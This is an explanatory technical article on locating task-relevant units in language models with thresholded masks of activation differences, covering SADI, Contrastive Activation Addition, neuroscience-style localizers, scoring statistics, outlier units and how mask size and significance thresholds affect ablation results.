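# Locating task-relevant units in a language model with thresholded masks of activation differences

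## Units, activations and contrasting examples

A language model is a neural network that takes a text as input and computes a probability for every possible next word or word fragment. It produces hundreds of thousands of intermediate numbers, and researchers who study the internals of these networks want to know which ones a given ability depends on. One method that takes little compute is to run the model on positive examples of a task and on matched negative ones, measure how much each internal element differs between the two, and keep the elements that differ most. The result is a binary mask, a list with a 1 for each selected element and a 0 for every other.

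Wang, Yang and Peng (2025) presented the mask in this form in *Semantics-Adaptive Activation Intervention*, at the International Conference on Learning Representations. Their method, Semantics-Adaptive Dynamic Intervention (SADI), uses the mask to change a model's answers without retraining it. Other researchers select elements in much the same way, but switch them off and measure what the model can no longer do.

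### The forward pass and its units

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token by a list of numbers called its hidden state. In Llama-2-7B, a model that Meta released in 2023 and that much of this literature uses, the hidden state has 4,096 coordinates. It passes through 32 layers, each with two parts. The attention part brings in information from earlier tokens, and the feed-forward part, or MLP (multilayer perceptron), processes each token separately. Both parts compute a vector of 4,096 numbers and add it to the hidden state. *On Large Language Models' Hallucination with Regard to Known Facts* (2024) gives the update for token $i$ at layer $l$ in one line:

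$$h_l(i) = h_{l-1}(i) + A_l(i) + M_l(i)$$

Here $h$ is the hidden state, $A$ is the output of attention and $M$ is the output of the MLP. Researchers also call the hidden state the residual stream because it is a running sum. After the last layer, a matrix converts the hidden state into 32,000 scores, one for each token in the vocabulary, which determine the probability that each token comes next. The whole computation from text to scores is called a forward pass.

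A mask can select three kinds of unit. The simplest is a single coordinate of the hidden state after a particular layer. The second is an attention head. Each Llama-2-7B layer has 32 heads that run in parallel (*Out-of-distribution generalization via composition*, 2024, table of models), and each head produces a vector of 128 numbers. The third is an MLP neuron. The MLP expands the hidden state from 4,096 numbers to 11,008 and then projects it back to 4,096 (*Mini-Sequence Transformer*, 2024, layer-by-layer printout), and each of the 11,008 numbers in the middle is the activation of one neuron.

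| Unit in Llama-2-7B | Activation at one token | Per layer | In 32 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden-state coordinate | one number | 4,096 | 131,072 |
| Attention head | vector of 128 numbers | 32 | 1,024 |
| MLP neuron | one number | 11,008 | 352,256 |

Larger models have many more neurons. According to figures in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026), Llama-3.1-70B has 80 layers of 28,672 neurons, or about 2.3 million in total.

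The choice of unit affects what an intervention does. A neuron's activation is the coefficient of one column in the matrix that projects back to the hidden state, so setting it to zero removes only that column's contribution at that point. A hidden-state coordinate is the sum of what the original token and every layer so far have put there. Setting coordinate 500 to zero after layer 20 erases that whole sum, though layer 21 can add to it again. The 131,072 coordinates are also far from independent, since coordinate 500 after layer 21 is its value after layer 20 plus whatever layer 21 adds.

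Heads raise a different problem, because a single entry in the mask covers 128 numbers that may have different effects. In *Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, Feng, Li and colleagues (2026) tested individual numbers in one head of Llama-2-7B-Chat, the seventh in layer 27, on a set of yes-or-no questions called BoolQ. The unmodified model answered 70.52% correctly. Applying SADI to the whole head raised this to 73.70%, but changing only number 84 gave 74.53%, and changing certain other numbers lowered accuracy. Number 84 was the best of the 32 they tried, one in every four, so its lead of less than a percentage point over the whole head could be luck, though luck is a less likely explanation for the spread of effects within the head.

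### The four steps

Whatever the unit, the technique has the same outline.

1. Contrast: run the model on pairs of inputs, one positive and one negative, and record every unit's activation at a chosen token, often the last.
2. Average: subtract each unit's activation on the negative input from its activation on the positive one, and average the result over all pairs.
3. Binarise: choose a threshold, and give a 1 to the units whose scores pass it and a 0 to the rest.
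4. Apply: on new inputs, change the activations of the units marked 1 while the model runs, and leave the others as they are.

In the last step, the researcher can steer or ablate the selected units. Steering is usually an attempt to improve the model. The researcher scales the units up or down to try to move the output in a wanted direction, such as towards more correct answers. Ablation is an experiment in which the researcher removes the units' contribution, by setting their activations to zero or a neutral value, and checks whether performance on the task falls. Both methods start from the same mask, which records where the large differences were but not their exact size, so any other information an intervention needs has to come from elsewhere.

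The results depend heavily on how the pairs are built. Feng and colleagues pair a positive example, which contains a right or good answer, with a negative one, which contains a wrong or poor answer. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) uses more closely matched pairs, in which the same multiple-choice question appears twice and only the answer letter at the end changes. One question asks whether the model consents to a change that would make it use more slang; the positive version ends with the letter for "yes" and the negative version with the letter for "no". The researchers record activations at the answer letter.

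The activation difference reflects every difference between the two inputs, wanted or not. In the multiple-choice format, the answer letter differs, and Panickssery and colleagues found that activations always separate by whether the letter was A or B. If the positive answer were always A, the average would mix consent with the letter A. Averaging cancels the letter's effect only if A and B are each the positive answer about equally often. An unwanted difference that points the same way in every pair, such as longer or more polite positive answers, remains however many pairs are averaged.

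### Steering vectors

The subtraction in step two has a long history in language models. Researchers had known since 2013 that arithmetic on word vectors captures some analogies, and work on image generators had found directions that add a smile to a face. By 2022, Subramani and colleagues could find vectors that made a language model produce a chosen sentence when added to its activations. But each vector required a separate run of gradient descent, the iterative search also used to train neural networks.

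In 2023, *Activation Addition*, by Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, replaced the search with a subtraction. They ran GPT-2-XL, whose hidden state has 1,600 coordinates, on two short prompts such as "Love" and "Hate" and took the difference between the hidden states at one layer. They then multiplied this difference by a strength coefficient and added it to the hidden state during a new forward pass. In one test, they subtracted the activations of a blank prompt from those of "weddings" and had the model continue a sentence about going up to a friend. At the best layer, more than 90% of continuations contained a wedding-related word, compared with roughly 2% without the vector. Adding the activations of the positive prompt alone worked less well, which supports using a contrast in practice, because subtracting the negative prompt's activations removes much of what any prompt would produce.

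The activation difference from a single pair is noisy, however, so Contrastive Activation Addition, the method of Panickssery and colleagues, averages the differences over hundreds of pairs. It adds the resulting vector at every token after the user's prompt. The method needs only forward passes, and they could build a vector in under five minutes on one graphics processor. On Llama 2 13B Chat, they measured the average probability of the answer that matched a given behaviour over 50 test questions. For corrigibility, roughly a willingness to accept correction, adding the vector raised this probability from 0.57 to 0.83 and subtracting it lowered it to 0.45. For sycophancy, adding the vector slightly lowered the probability, from 0.63 to 0.60, when it should have raised it.

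Researchers still use averaged differences. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) builds its vectors this way and calls the method simple and well supported. But the name "difference of means" covers more than one procedure. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) points out that some work cited under this name takes the leading principal component of the paired differences (the direction along which they vary most), and that Activation Addition does not average.

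None of these vectors selects units within the hidden state. A vector from Contrastive Activation Addition changes all 4,096 coordinates of a layer, and by the same amounts for every input. The closest precursor to the mask is Inference-Time Intervention, which Kenneth Li and colleagues published in 2023. They trained a small classifier on each attention head to tell true answers from false ones, kept the K heads whose classifiers did best, and shifted only those. SADI selects units directly from activation differences, without training a classifier, and covers neurons and hidden-state coordinates as well as heads. It also scales the current input's activations instead of adding a fixed vector.

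### The functional localizer

The use of masks in experiments comes from neuroscience. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) records changes in blood oxygen, a proxy for neural activity, in small blocks of brain tissue called voxels. Researchers long averaged these recordings across people, location by location. Because language areas vary slightly in position from person to person, the averages blurred them with neighbouring areas. A functional localizer avoids this blurring by using a short scan, with a fixed set of target and control stimuli, to find the relevant region in each person separately. Later experiments then examine that region.

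Fedorenko, Hsieh and colleagues (2010), in *New Method for fMRI Investigations of Language*, built a localizer for language. Their 37 participants read or heard sentences such as "THE DOG CHASED THE CAT ALL DAY LONG" and strings of pronounceable non-words such as "CRON DACTOR DID MAMP FAMBED BLALK THE MALVITE". Both involve letters and sounds, but only the sentences have word meanings that combine into a whole. The differences between people were as large as the researchers had feared. No voxel responded significantly more to sentences than to non-words in more than 18 of the 25 participants in the first two experiments.

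Two of Fedorenko and colleagues' precautions apply equally to language models. A voxel might respond more to sentences than to non-words because sentences are more interesting and readers pay more attention to them. The second experiment therefore added a memory test that is harder for non-words, which should draw more attention to those, and the activations looked similar. They also chose the voxels and measured them on separate data. Some voxels pass a threshold partly because of random noise, and measuring them on the same recordings would count that noise as a real response. They set aside one run of each scan for the measurement, and 13 regions passed their tests or came close.

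AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, applied the localizer to language models. They presented each model with 240 sentences of 12 words and 240 strings of 12 non-words, recorded the hidden state after every layer, and selected the coordinates that responded most strongly to sentences relative to non-words. For Llama-3-8B, which has the same number of layers and coordinates as Llama-2-7B, they chose from 131,072 units. The stimuli form two matched sets rather than pairs, but this doesn't change the average, because with equal numbers the mean of the pairwise differences equals the difference between the two means. It makes sense to find the units separately in each model, as with regions in each brain, because there is no reason to expect coordinate 500 of one model to correspond to coordinate 500 of another.

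Ablating the selected units reduced language performance far more than ablating random units did. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units within large language models* (2025) has since applied selection and ablation to finer grammatical distinctions.

### Responding and mattering

An fMRI localizer alone cannot show that a region is necessary. Neuroscientists test necessity by studying patients with brain damage. People with damage confined to the language areas lose much of their language but often keep arithmetic and general reasoning. The two kinds of evidence can disagree, as in *The Language Network Is Recruited but Not Required for Nonverbal Event Semantics*, a brain study that selected the voxels most responsive to sentences.

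*When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) looked for neurons specific to Chinese or to English and ablated the highest-ranked ones. When neurons were ranked by an estimate of their effect on the model's predictions, ablating the Chinese neurons hurt Chinese significantly more than English in all 17 models, but ablating the English neurons hurt English significantly more than Chinese in only five. When neurons were ranked by the difference in activation between the two languages, each of these results held in seven of nine models. The paper's explanation is that a neuron may fire strongly for one language "without being causally load-bearing". However, the activation ranking did better than the effect ranking on English.

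A unit that responds differently to positive and negative examples may still be unimportant for the task. It may respond to an incidental feature of the positive examples. It may also carry information about the task that no later layer uses, or that other units also supply, so removing it does not affect performance. Conversely, a unit that the model needs for the task may be similarly active on both sets of examples, so its average difference is near zero and the mask leaves it out. A large activation difference is therefore evidence that a unit distinguishes the two sets, but determining whether the task depends on that unit requires an intervention.

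## Scoring every unit by its activation difference

SADI builds its pairs from questions with known answers. The positive input is a question followed by the right answer, and the negative input is the same question followed by a random wrong answer. The two inputs are identical up to the answer, so any difference in activation has to come from the answer. TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions, has no wrong options, so SADI leaves the answer blank in the negative input.

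A blank answer is a poor control because only the positive input ends in a name or a date. Every unit that reacts to having just read a name will therefore show a difference, in the same direction in every pair. The mask may still improve the model's answers, but that wouldn't show that its units separate truth from falsehood. A random wrong answer is a better control, although it doesn't remove consistent differences in length or wording.

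Localizers have the same problem to varying degrees. AlKhamissi and colleagues also looked for units involved in theory of mind, the ability to reason about what other people believe. They compared stories in which a character holds a false belief with stories in which a photograph, map or sign is out of date. These match closely because both contain a wrong representation of the world, and differ in whether it is a character's belief. For reasoning, they compared hard arithmetic problems with easy ones. This match is looser, since hard problems tend to have bigger numbers.

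Grammar allows more closely matched pairs. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) used BLiMP, a benchmark covering 67 grammatical phenomena. Each phenomenon has 1,000 pairs of sentences, and each pair consists of a grammatical sentence and a minimally different ungrammatical version. Two of the phenomena test the same rule, but one changes the noun ("this cat" against "this cats") and the other changes the determiner ("this cat" against "these cat"). The masks for the two shared 86% of their units, which suggests that the units were not reacting to the particular word that changed.

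Even so, some of the "agreement" units probably respond to any change of word. Kryvosheieva and colleagues replaced a noun or a verb in grammatical sentences with another of similar length and frequency, which changes the meaning but leaves the grammar intact. Masks built from these pairs shared 13.3% of their units with the agreement masks. They treat this overlap as low, and it is a little below the 15 to 23% that different kinds of agreement share with one another. But it is above the 6 to 8% that agreement shares with other grammatical phenomena.

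### Where to read the activations

Most researchers read the activations at the last token because attention cannot draw on later tokens, so only the last position can reflect the whole input. At any token before the two inputs diverge, the activations are identical and their difference is zero.

If both inputs end in a full stop, the last token is the same in both, so any activation difference there must come from earlier tokens. In SADI the last token is part of the answer, so the difference also reflects which word the answer ends in. As with the answer letters A and B, averaging removes this effect only if right and wrong answers end in much the same range of words.

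The alternative is to average activations over all tokens. AlKhamissi and colleagues used the last token's activations for language but averaged over tokens for reasoning and theory of mind. Averaging keeps information that appears in the middle of a story and may have weakened by the last token, but it also shrinks differences confined to a few tokens. If two 60-token inputs differ only in the last six tokens, an activation difference of 1.0 at each of those six becomes 0.1 after averaging.

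### The mean difference and its variants

With $N$ pairs, the score of unit $u$ is

$$d_u = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[a_u(x_i^+) - a_u(x_i^-)\right]$$

where $a_u(x)$ is the unit's activation at the chosen token of input $x$. For an attention head in Llama-2-7B, the formula gives 128 differences, which the researcher has to reduce to one score. The length of the vector is one option. The plain average of its entries is another, but it can be close to zero for a head whose entries all move a lot in opposite directions.

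When a unit's score is a single number, the main choices are whether to ignore the sign of the difference and whether to divide by the spread. The table shows how much these choices matter for four invented units, each measured on three pairs. The last column is the paired t-statistic, the mean difference divided by its standard error, $t_u = d_u / (s_u/\sqrt{N})$, where $s_u$ is the standard deviation of the differences.

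| Unit | Differences over three pairs | Mean | Absolute mean | Standard deviation | Paired t |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9, 1.1, 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 17.3 |
| B | 40, −35, 10 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 37.7 | 0.2 |
| C | −2.0, −2.2, −1.8 | −2.0 | 2.0 | 0.2 | −17.3 |
| D | 0.1, −0.1, 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |

Suppose the mask keeps two units. The signed mean selects B and A, the absolute mean selects B and C, and the absolute t-statistic selects A and C, which tie. Unit B ranks first under both means, even though its difference never has the same sign for three pairs in a row. Unit C's activation falls as reliably as A's rises, but the signed mean ranks C last, behind a unit that doesn't react.

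SADI keeps the K largest differences, but the paper doesn't specify whether a large negative difference counts as large, so anyone who wants to rebuild its masks has to check the released code. There is little reason to use a signed rule for hidden-state coordinates. If we reversed the sign of coordinate 500 in every weight that writes to it or reads from it, a model like Llama would produce exactly the same text, but a signed rule might include the coordinate in the mask before the reversal and exclude it afterward.

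Localizer studies use a third quantity, the difference in magnitude. Kryvosheieva and colleagues, following AlKhamissi and colleagues, take the absolute value of each activation before comparing the two sets. This can give different results from taking the absolute value of the difference. A unit that goes from −3 on negative examples to +3 on positive ones has a difference of 6, but it scores zero because its magnitude is 3 on both. A unit that goes from −3 to −5 has a negative difference but a positive score. Using magnitude makes sense by analogy with the brain, where a voxel responds more or less strongly. But a hidden-state coordinate can be positive or negative, and this score misses any distinction carried only by the sign.

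Both groups then compute Welch's t-statistic, which compares two sets of measurements without assuming that they have the same variance:

$$t_u = \frac{\bar{m}_u^+ - \bar{m}_u^-}{\sqrt{(s_u^+)^2/N^+ + (s_u^-)^2/N^-}}$$

Here $\bar{m}$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the magnitudes in each set, and $N$ is the number of examples. They keep the units with the highest positive values, which excludes any unit whose magnitude is reliably lower on the positive examples.

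Welch's t-test does not use the pairing. This is correct for sentences and non-words, which are two separate lists, but it discards information when the examples are matched pairs. Suppose unit A's activations were 10, 20 and 30 on the negative examples and 10.9, 21.1 and 31.0 on the positive ones. The differences are the ones in the table, and the paired t is 17.3. Welch's t is only 0.12, because its denominator includes the large variation between sentences, which the two members of each pair share. A unit that responds slightly but consistently to grammar, and strongly to what the sentence is about, would score high on a paired test and low on Welch's.

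Work on whole steering vectors provides some evidence on the value of dividing by the spread. In *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026) built vectors by Contrastive Activation Addition for six models and 38 datasets. For each vector, they divided the squared length of the mean difference by the total variance within the positive and negative sets. For a single unit and sets of equal size n, this ratio is t²/n, where t is Welch's t on signed activations. They also measured how steeply the model's preference for the wanted answer rose as they increased the steering strength. The ratio correlated with this slope at 0.76 and did better overall than the three more elaborate geometric measures they tried.

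They also made artificial data in which they knew the true direction of a feature. The ratio of the difference to the noise had a rank correlation of 0.91 with how well the mean difference matched that direction, so a high ratio is a fair sign that the mean difference reflects a real feature. However, they didn't compare the ratio with the raw size of the difference, so their result can't show that dividing by the noise helps. A good vector also doesn't guarantee a good choice of individual units.

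### Large activations and late layers

Multiplying all of a unit's activations by 1,000 multiplies its mean difference by 1,000 but leaves its t-statistic unchanged. Unit B's activations are on a larger scale than the other units', so its noise alone is enough to produce a larger mean difference than their signal does. A mask based on the raw difference will therefore favour units with large activations, whether or not they have much to do with the task.

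It will also favour late layers. Each layer adds to the hidden state, so the difference between the two inputs accumulates in the same way:

$$\Delta h_l = \Delta h_{l-1} + \Delta A_l + \Delta M_l$$

The hidden state generally grows with depth, and differences tend to grow with it. If layer 10 makes coordinate 500 differ between right and wrong answers, the difference also persists through layers 11 to 32 unless a later layer cancels it, so one layer's change can fill 23 places in the mask. In SADI, the top hidden-state coordinates and neurons cluster in the last layers. Neuron activations don't accumulate across layers as the hidden state does, but a late layer probably has to write larger values to make much difference to a hidden state that is already large.

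The clustering in the last layers isn't good evidence that the model does the relevant work there, since the score would produce much the same pattern without any such specialisation. The last layers may still do that work, particularly as they are closest to the choice of the next word.

The pattern is more mixed with a t-statistic. Kryvosheieva and colleagues ran one version of their search on the outputs of attention and of the MLP before the model adds them to the hidden state, which also avoids the accumulation. Units for subject-verb agreement were concentrated in the final layers, while those for ellipsis, quantifiers and several other phenomena were in the first layers. Few were in the middle layers. The units selected for agreement were mostly MLP outputs. Those selected for phenomena that link distant words, such as a question word and the gap it fills, were mostly attention outputs,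 which is consistent with attention's role in moving information between positions in the text.

### The outlier objection

Some units in a language model have far larger activations than their neighbours on almost any input. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, cite work that found activations up to 20 times larger than others in the same layer. They argue that a method based on activation differences is prone to select these outlier units because their activations are so large. They also cite work showing that merely storing such units' values less precisely can ruin a model's performance. AlKhamissi and colleagues' models stopped producing sensible text when their "language" units were ablated, but this might have been caused by the loss of a few outliers, which would damage any ability.

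Hanna and colleagues did not check whether the selected units were outliers. Their argument also applies better to SADI than to the method they criticized, in which AlKhamissi and colleagues ranked units by Welch's t. If a unit's activations and their spread are both 20 times larger, t stays the same, so size alone won't get a unit into the mask. An outlier could still be selected if its activations differed reliably between sentences and non-words, and there is no reason why they shouldn't.

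AlKhamissi and colleagues ablated random units for comparison, but the result is inconclusive. They drew these units from outside the mask, so the control excluded any outliers the mask contained.

Kryvosheieva and colleagues have a reply, though it addresses outliers in general and not this paper. For each grammatical phenomenon, they split the 1,000 pairs into two halves, built a mask of the top 1% of units from each half, and measured the share of units that the two masks had in common. Averaged over seven models, the overlap ranged from 63% to 95% depending on the phenomenon. Two random masks of that size would share 1%. In Llama-3.2-3B, which has 86,016 hidden-state coordinates across its layers, each mask has 860 units. Two such masks would share about nine units by chance and about 540 at 63% overlap.

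A mask might be stable only because it selects the same outlier units each time, so they added a control. They took only the grammatical sentences and relabelled half of them as ungrammatical, which gave 500 false pairs. They split these into two sets of 250 and built a mask from each. If outliers were selected because their activations were large or variable, they should be selected under false labels too, and the two masks should overlap heavily. The average overlap was 1.03%.

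This would be a strong test of a raw difference, because under false labels units like B would still have the largest absolute differences in both halves, and the overlap would be high. With a t-statistic, the result is almost certain in advance. When the labels mean nothing, large and small units have roughly the same distribution of t-values, so each has about a 1% chance of reaching the top 1%. The overlap should then be near 1% whether the real masks contain many outliers or none.

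The relabelling also removes the real contrast, because every sentence in the control is grammatical. A unit with enormous activations that are reliably somewhat larger after a grammatical sentence would appear in both halves of the real data but not in the control, which is the pattern Kryvosheieva and colleagues found. Their control makes it unlikely that noise in very large units explains the stable masks, and its smaller number of pairs (250 per half instead of 500) is too small a difference to explain a drop from at least 63% to 1%. But the control doesn't rule out large units that respond to grammar, and ablating one could hurt the model for reasons unconnected with grammar.

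Better evidence is that the masks for different phenomena differ too much for a fixed group of outliers to be filling them. No unit in any of the seven models was in all 67 masks, and the masks for some pairs of phenomena overlapped by as little as 0.05%.

A few outlier units could still be present in many of the masks. A mask in Gemma-3-4B has 870 units, so ten outliers among them would hardly change the overlap. One Gemma unit was in the masks for 52 of the 67 phenomena, and Gemma also lost the most accuracy of the models when the researchers ablated the selected units. This may be a coincidence, and the paper doesn't report how large that unit's activations are. Comparing the selected units' typical activations with those of their neighbours would be a direct check, as would excluding the units with the largest activations and building the masks again. Neither group reports having done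 either.

Stability is limited evidence, partly because a computer program generated BLiMP's sentences from templates, so both halves share the templates' quirks. Kryvosheieva and colleagues therefore compared their masks with masks from three other sets of sentences, and the overlap was significantly above chance. They also found no significant relationship between how stable a phenomenon's mask was and how much damage ablation did. A unit can evidently respond consistently to a contrast without the model depending on it much.

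### How many pairs are needed

With the raw difference, the number of pairs needed depends on the noisiest units. The average over $N$ pairs has a standard error of $s_u/\sqrt{N}$. If unit B had no real difference but kept its standard deviation of 37.7, its average over 150 pairs would typically be off by about 3, which is more than the true difference of A or C. Reducing that error to 1 would take about 1,400 pairs. Dividing by the spread handles such units with much less work than collecting more data.

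SADI needed about 150 pairs to steer successfully on COPA, a benchmark in which the model picks the more plausible cause or effect of an event. Successful steering is a weaker requirement than finding the same units every time, since two quite different masks might improve the answers about equally.

The evidence suggests that stable masks require a few hundred pairs. Kryvosheieva and colleagues got their overlaps of 63 to 95% with 500 pairs in each half. The overlap was somewhat lower when they used five sets of 200 pairs and counted only the units common to all five masks, which is a stricter test. Another of their sources had only 40 pairs, and the masks from its two halves of 20 overlapped less with each other than the mask from the whole set did with the one from BLiMP. They attributed this to the small sample.

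The language localizer uses 240 examples per set, more than double the 96 that a human participant typically sees. For theory of mind, AlKhamissi and colleagues had only 10 stories of each kind. That is enough to find the network in a brain, where researchers know roughly where to look, but the search in a language model covers something like 100,000 units. With 10 stories per set, 1% of units will have a t above about 2.55 by chance. To reach that value on average, a unit has to differ between the two kinds of story by about 1.1 standard deviations. With 240 examples per set, a unit can reach the 1% threshold on average with a difference of only 0.2 standard deviations.

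A mask of the top 1% always contains 1% of the units, even if few of them are task-relevant, so you can't tell from the mask whether the sample was too small. When AlKhamissi and colleagues ablated their theory-of-mind units, the results differed from model to model. They suggest that systems for theory of mind may be sparser, more complex or harder to identify than the one for language. The small number of stories is a simpler possible explanation, which their experiment can't rule out.

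### Whether a coordinate is a natural unit

Using any of these scores assumes that the units are the right things to score, which is doubtful for hidden-state coordinates. In Llama-2-7B, we can apply any rotation of the 4,096-dimensional hidden-state space to everything the layers write into the hidden state, and undo it in every matrix that reads from the hidden state. With a small adjustment to the normalisation steps, the model computes exactly what it did before, but every coordinate is now a mixture of the old ones, so the scores are different.

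How much of a difference a mask captures can depend heavily on the direction of that difference. Suppose that the positive and negative examples differ along a single direction by a distance of 1. If this direction lies along coordinate 500, that coordinate scores 1, the others score 0, and a mask with a single entry captures the whole difference. If the direction is spread evenly over all 4,096 coordinates, each scores 1/64, or about 0.016. A mask of 41 coordinates, or 1% of the total, then captures only 1% of the squared difference, even though the model can distinguish the examples equally well in both cases.

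Treating neurons as separate units is easier to justify, because the MLP applies a nonlinear function to each neuron's value separately, so rotating the neurons would change what the network computes. Attention heads are also distinct units, because each has its own attention pattern. But the 128 numbers within a head can be rotated like the hidden state, which makes it harder to interpret Feng and colleagues' finding that one of those numbers did better than the whole head.

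The rotation argument concerns what the architecture allows, and training may still favour some coordinates over others. The outlier units suggest that it does, since a hidden state with no preferred axes would not be expected to concentrate its largest values in a few of them. High overlap between two halves of the data isn't evidence of preferred axes, because the average difference over 500 pairs would be about as stable in any rotated version of the model.

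Kryvosheieva and colleagues acknowledge that they worked only in the model's native coordinates, and that other representations might reveal structure they missed. They add that keeping a fixed top percentage of units may overlook grammar that is spread over many units. When a distinction is spread out, the scores fall off gradually, so there is no obvious cutoff.

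## Choosing how many units the mask keeps

A score ranks the units, and the threshold decides how far down the ranking the mask goes. If $s_u$ is the score of unit $u$ and $\tau$ is the threshold, the mask is

$$m_u = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s_u \geq \tau \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

SADI keeps the K units with the largest activation differences and tunes K for each task. Localizer studies usually keep a fixed share of all units, such as 1%. In *On Emergent Social World Models*, Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026) studied theory of mind and pragmatics (working out what a speaker means from the context). They instead kept the units that passed a significance test, up to 1% of the model.

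### Fixed numbers and fixed shares

Keeping a fixed number of units and keeping a fixed share of them differ only when a researcher moves to another model. In Llama-2-7B, which has 131,072 hidden-state coordinates, a 1% mask keeps 1,310 units and a 0.125% mask keeps 163. AlKhamissi and colleagues used the same shares for every model, so their 1% mask has 368 units in Gemma-2B and 2,048 in Llama-2-13B. Using a fixed share assumes that a model with more units uses proportionally more of them for language, while using a fixed number assumes that the task needs the same number of units in a model of any size. There is little evidence for either assumption.

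They ablated the top 0.125, 0.25, 0.5 and 1% of units in turn. The table gives the accuracy of four of their ten models on BLiMP, where guessing would score 50%.

| Model | Units in the top 0.125% | Intact | Top 0.125% removed | Top 0.25% | Top 0.5% | Top 1% | Random 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 46 | 81.1 | 56.3 | 54.5 | 52.5 | 51.6 | 72.2 |
| Llama-2-7B | 163 | 85.6 | 66.9 | 64.2 | 57.1 | 56.0 | 84.5 |
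| Llama-2-13B | 256 | 84.8 | 81.4 | 74.8 | 51.2 | 51.4 | 83.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 163 | 81.9 | 79.6 | 77.0 | 77.6 | 67.2 | 81.7 |

Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B both lose a lot of accuracy when 1% of their units are removed. At 0.125%, which is 163 units in each model, Llama-2-7B still loses a lot but Llama-3.1-8B loses little, so a researcher who tried only that percentage would conclude that Llama-3.1-8B hardly depends on its language units. Mask size also doesn't predict the damage across models, since removing 46 units from Gemma-2B does far more harm than removing 256 from Llama-2-13B. Once a model's accuracy is at chance, it can't fall much further. Llama-2-13B is already at chance with 0.5% removed, so the flat result from 0.5% to 1% doesn't show that the second thousand units are unimportant.

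A larger mask does more damage whether or not its units are well chosen. Kryvosheieva and colleagues compared masks of 0.5, 1 and 5% with random masks of the same sizes, averaging over all their phenomena and models.

| Share removed | Accuracy lost, selected units | Accuracy lost, random units | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5.34 points | 0.97 | 4.37 |
| 1% | 7.61 | 1.68 | 5.93 |
| 5% | 15.17 | 12.72 | 2.45 |

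The 5% mask has the largest effect but provides the weakest evidence about its units, because removing a random 5% does nearly as much harm. The difference between removing selected and random units is largest at 1%. Removing the top-ranked 0.5% of units lowers performance by 5.34 points, and removing the next 0.5% lowers it by another 2.27. This suggests that higher-ranked units matter more, although the effects of removing different units may not add up.

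The effect of enlarging a theory-of-mind mask varies between models, which testing a single share of units would not show. AlKhamissi and colleagues removed the top 1% of units and then the top 2%, and tested the models on questions about characters' beliefs. In Mistral-7B-Instruct, removing the selected units did more harm than removing random ones at both sizes, and the difference grew from 6.0 to 10.5 points. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, there was almost no difference at 1%, but at 2% removing random units did about 10 points more harm than removing the selected ones.

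### Significance tests

Unlike a fixed share, a significance test can leave the mask empty. But at the usual 5% level, one unit in 20 passes by chance, which adds up to many units in a language model. The table shows how many of 131,072 units each rule would keep if none truly differed between the positive and negative examples.

| Rule | Units kept by chance |
|---|---|
| Top 0.125% | 163 |
| Top 1% | 1,310 |
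| p < 0.05, uncorrected | about 6,550 on average |
| p < 0.05, uncorrected, at most 1% | usually 1,310 |
| p < 0.05 with Bonferroni correction | usually none |

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, which here gives 0.05/131,072, or about 0.0000004. With a few hundred examples, a unit needs a t-value of about 5.1 to pass, compared with about 2 without the correction. This is stricter than necessary because the tests are far from independent. A milder correction controls the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false positives among the units that pass. If 1,310 units pass with this rate controlled at 5%, up to about 65 of them should be false positives on average.

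Tsvilodub and colleagues correct for multiple comparisons, but their main text doesn't name the method. The choice of method affects the mask's size only when fewer than 1% of the units pass the significance test. They report that this often happened with their strictest localizer, which suggests that the 1% cap usually determined the size with the others. When the cap determines the size, the mask keeps the top 1% of units by absolute t-value, and the researcher also learns that at least 1% passed the test.

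The number of units that pass also depends on the amount of data. With 240 examples in each set, a unit must differ by about 0.46 standard deviations to reach a t of 5.1 on average. With 1,000 examples per set, 0.23 is enough. Almost any unit will differ a little between two sets of texts, so with a large enough sample, most of the model's units would pass. The test can show that a difference is unlikely to be noise, but not that it is large or that the task depends on it.

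### A stricter test

Tsvilodub and colleagues also tried a stricter rule from brain imaging, the minimum statistic. One of their localizers has several kinds of target story, including some about false beliefs and some about desires, and several kinds of control story. The simple rule pools all the targets and all the controls and computes one t-value per unit. The stricter rule computes a t-value for every pairing of a target set with a control set and gives the unit the lowest one. A unit that responds to false beliefs but not to desires should score too low to be selected.

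Their formula, however, scores each unit by its lowest signed t-value, and the cap then ranks units by the absolute value of that score. A unit with t-values of 3, 4 and −6 therefore scores −6 and ranks above a unit with a t-value of 5 in every comparison. Unless the code treats negative values separately, the first unit can enter the mask because of a single comparison in the wrong direction.

The stricter rule didn't produce a clearly better mask. Tsvilodub and colleagues compared the rules on two localizers. The two masks shared 50% of their units for one localizer and 66% for the other, and ablating them didn't have credibly different effects on theory of mind or pragmatics. They suggest that a subset of the units may cause the damage. Their experiment may also have been too noisy to detect a modest difference.

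The stricter masks also generalized less well to new stimuli. The researchers chose units using 90% of the stimuli, checked whether those units still responded differently on the other 10%, and repeated this ten times. For these localizers, the difference was significant in at least eight of the ten rounds with the simple rule, but in only five to seven with the stricter rule. One likely reason is that each separate comparison uses only some of the stories, so its t-value is noisier than the pooled one.

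### One ranking or a quota for each layer

All these rules use a single ranking of the whole model. The alternative is to set a quota for each layer. In Llama-2-7B, a 1% quota would keep 41 of the 4,096 coordinates in each of the 32 layers. The total would be 1,312 units, almost the same as before, but spread evenly over the layers.

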